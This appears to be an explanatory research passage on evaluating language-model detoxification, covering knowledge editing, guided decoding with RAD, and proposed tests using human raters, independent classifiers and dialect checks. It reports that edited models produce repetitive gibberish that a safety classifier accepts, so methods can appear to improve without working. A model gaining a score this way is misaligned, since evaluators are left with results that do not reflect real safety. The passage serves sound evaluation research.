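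High perplexity can flag odd text, but perplexity can also fall as a text becomes useless. Once a text repeats "Car. Car. Car.", for example, a language model easily predicts the next "Car". In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found outputs like this among responses that a safety classifier had accepted, a problem they call pseudo-detoxification.

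One study tested knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights so that it responds safely to particular harmful requests. Strong edits removed nearly all unsafe responses to 50 test requests, but Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost nothing except repetition. Making more and larger weight updates generally led to fewer unsafe responses and more repetition, although Qwen2-7B was an exception with one of the two editing methods.

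Guided decoding doesn't change the model's weights, so these failure rates don't apply to it directly, but RAD's text also becomes more repetitive at extreme guidance strengths (β). In Deng and Raffel's tests on LLaMA 65B, the ratio of distinct word pairs to text length fell from 0.81 at β = 100 to 0.70 at β = 500.

Dong and colleagues suggest counting both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. This count would also suit guided decoding, because a method could no longer improve its result by replacing insults with repetitive gibberish. But their detector only catches severe repetition, so bland or irrelevant answers would need another check.

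### Tests that would say more

Human ratings would be the most direct test. Raters should see each continuation with its prompt, since "the Middle East and the United" looks harmless without "Go back to" before it. They shouldn't know which method produced the text, and they should judge whether it makes sense and whether it is toxic. Random samples are inefficient when toxicity is rare. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 texts would contain about three toxic ones. Researchers could add texts on which two classifiers disagree, and correct for these additions when calculating the overall rate.

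Larger tests should use a classifier whose training data and annotators differ from the reward model's. Detoxify is a weak choice for methods trained on Jigsaw comments because it was trained on them too. Comparing methods at equal perplexity, across several guidance strengths, would also prevent a method from scoring better merely because it uses stronger guidance.

Dialect needs a separate test because an average over all prompts could easily hide a difference between dialects. Researchers could write the same harmless messages in African-American English and standard American English and check whether guidance suppresses one version more than the other.

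Researchers can measure false alarms without a toxicity classifier. They could collect harmless sentences that mention minorities, quote abuse to condemn it, or use reclaimed slurs, and compare each sentence's probability with and without guidance.
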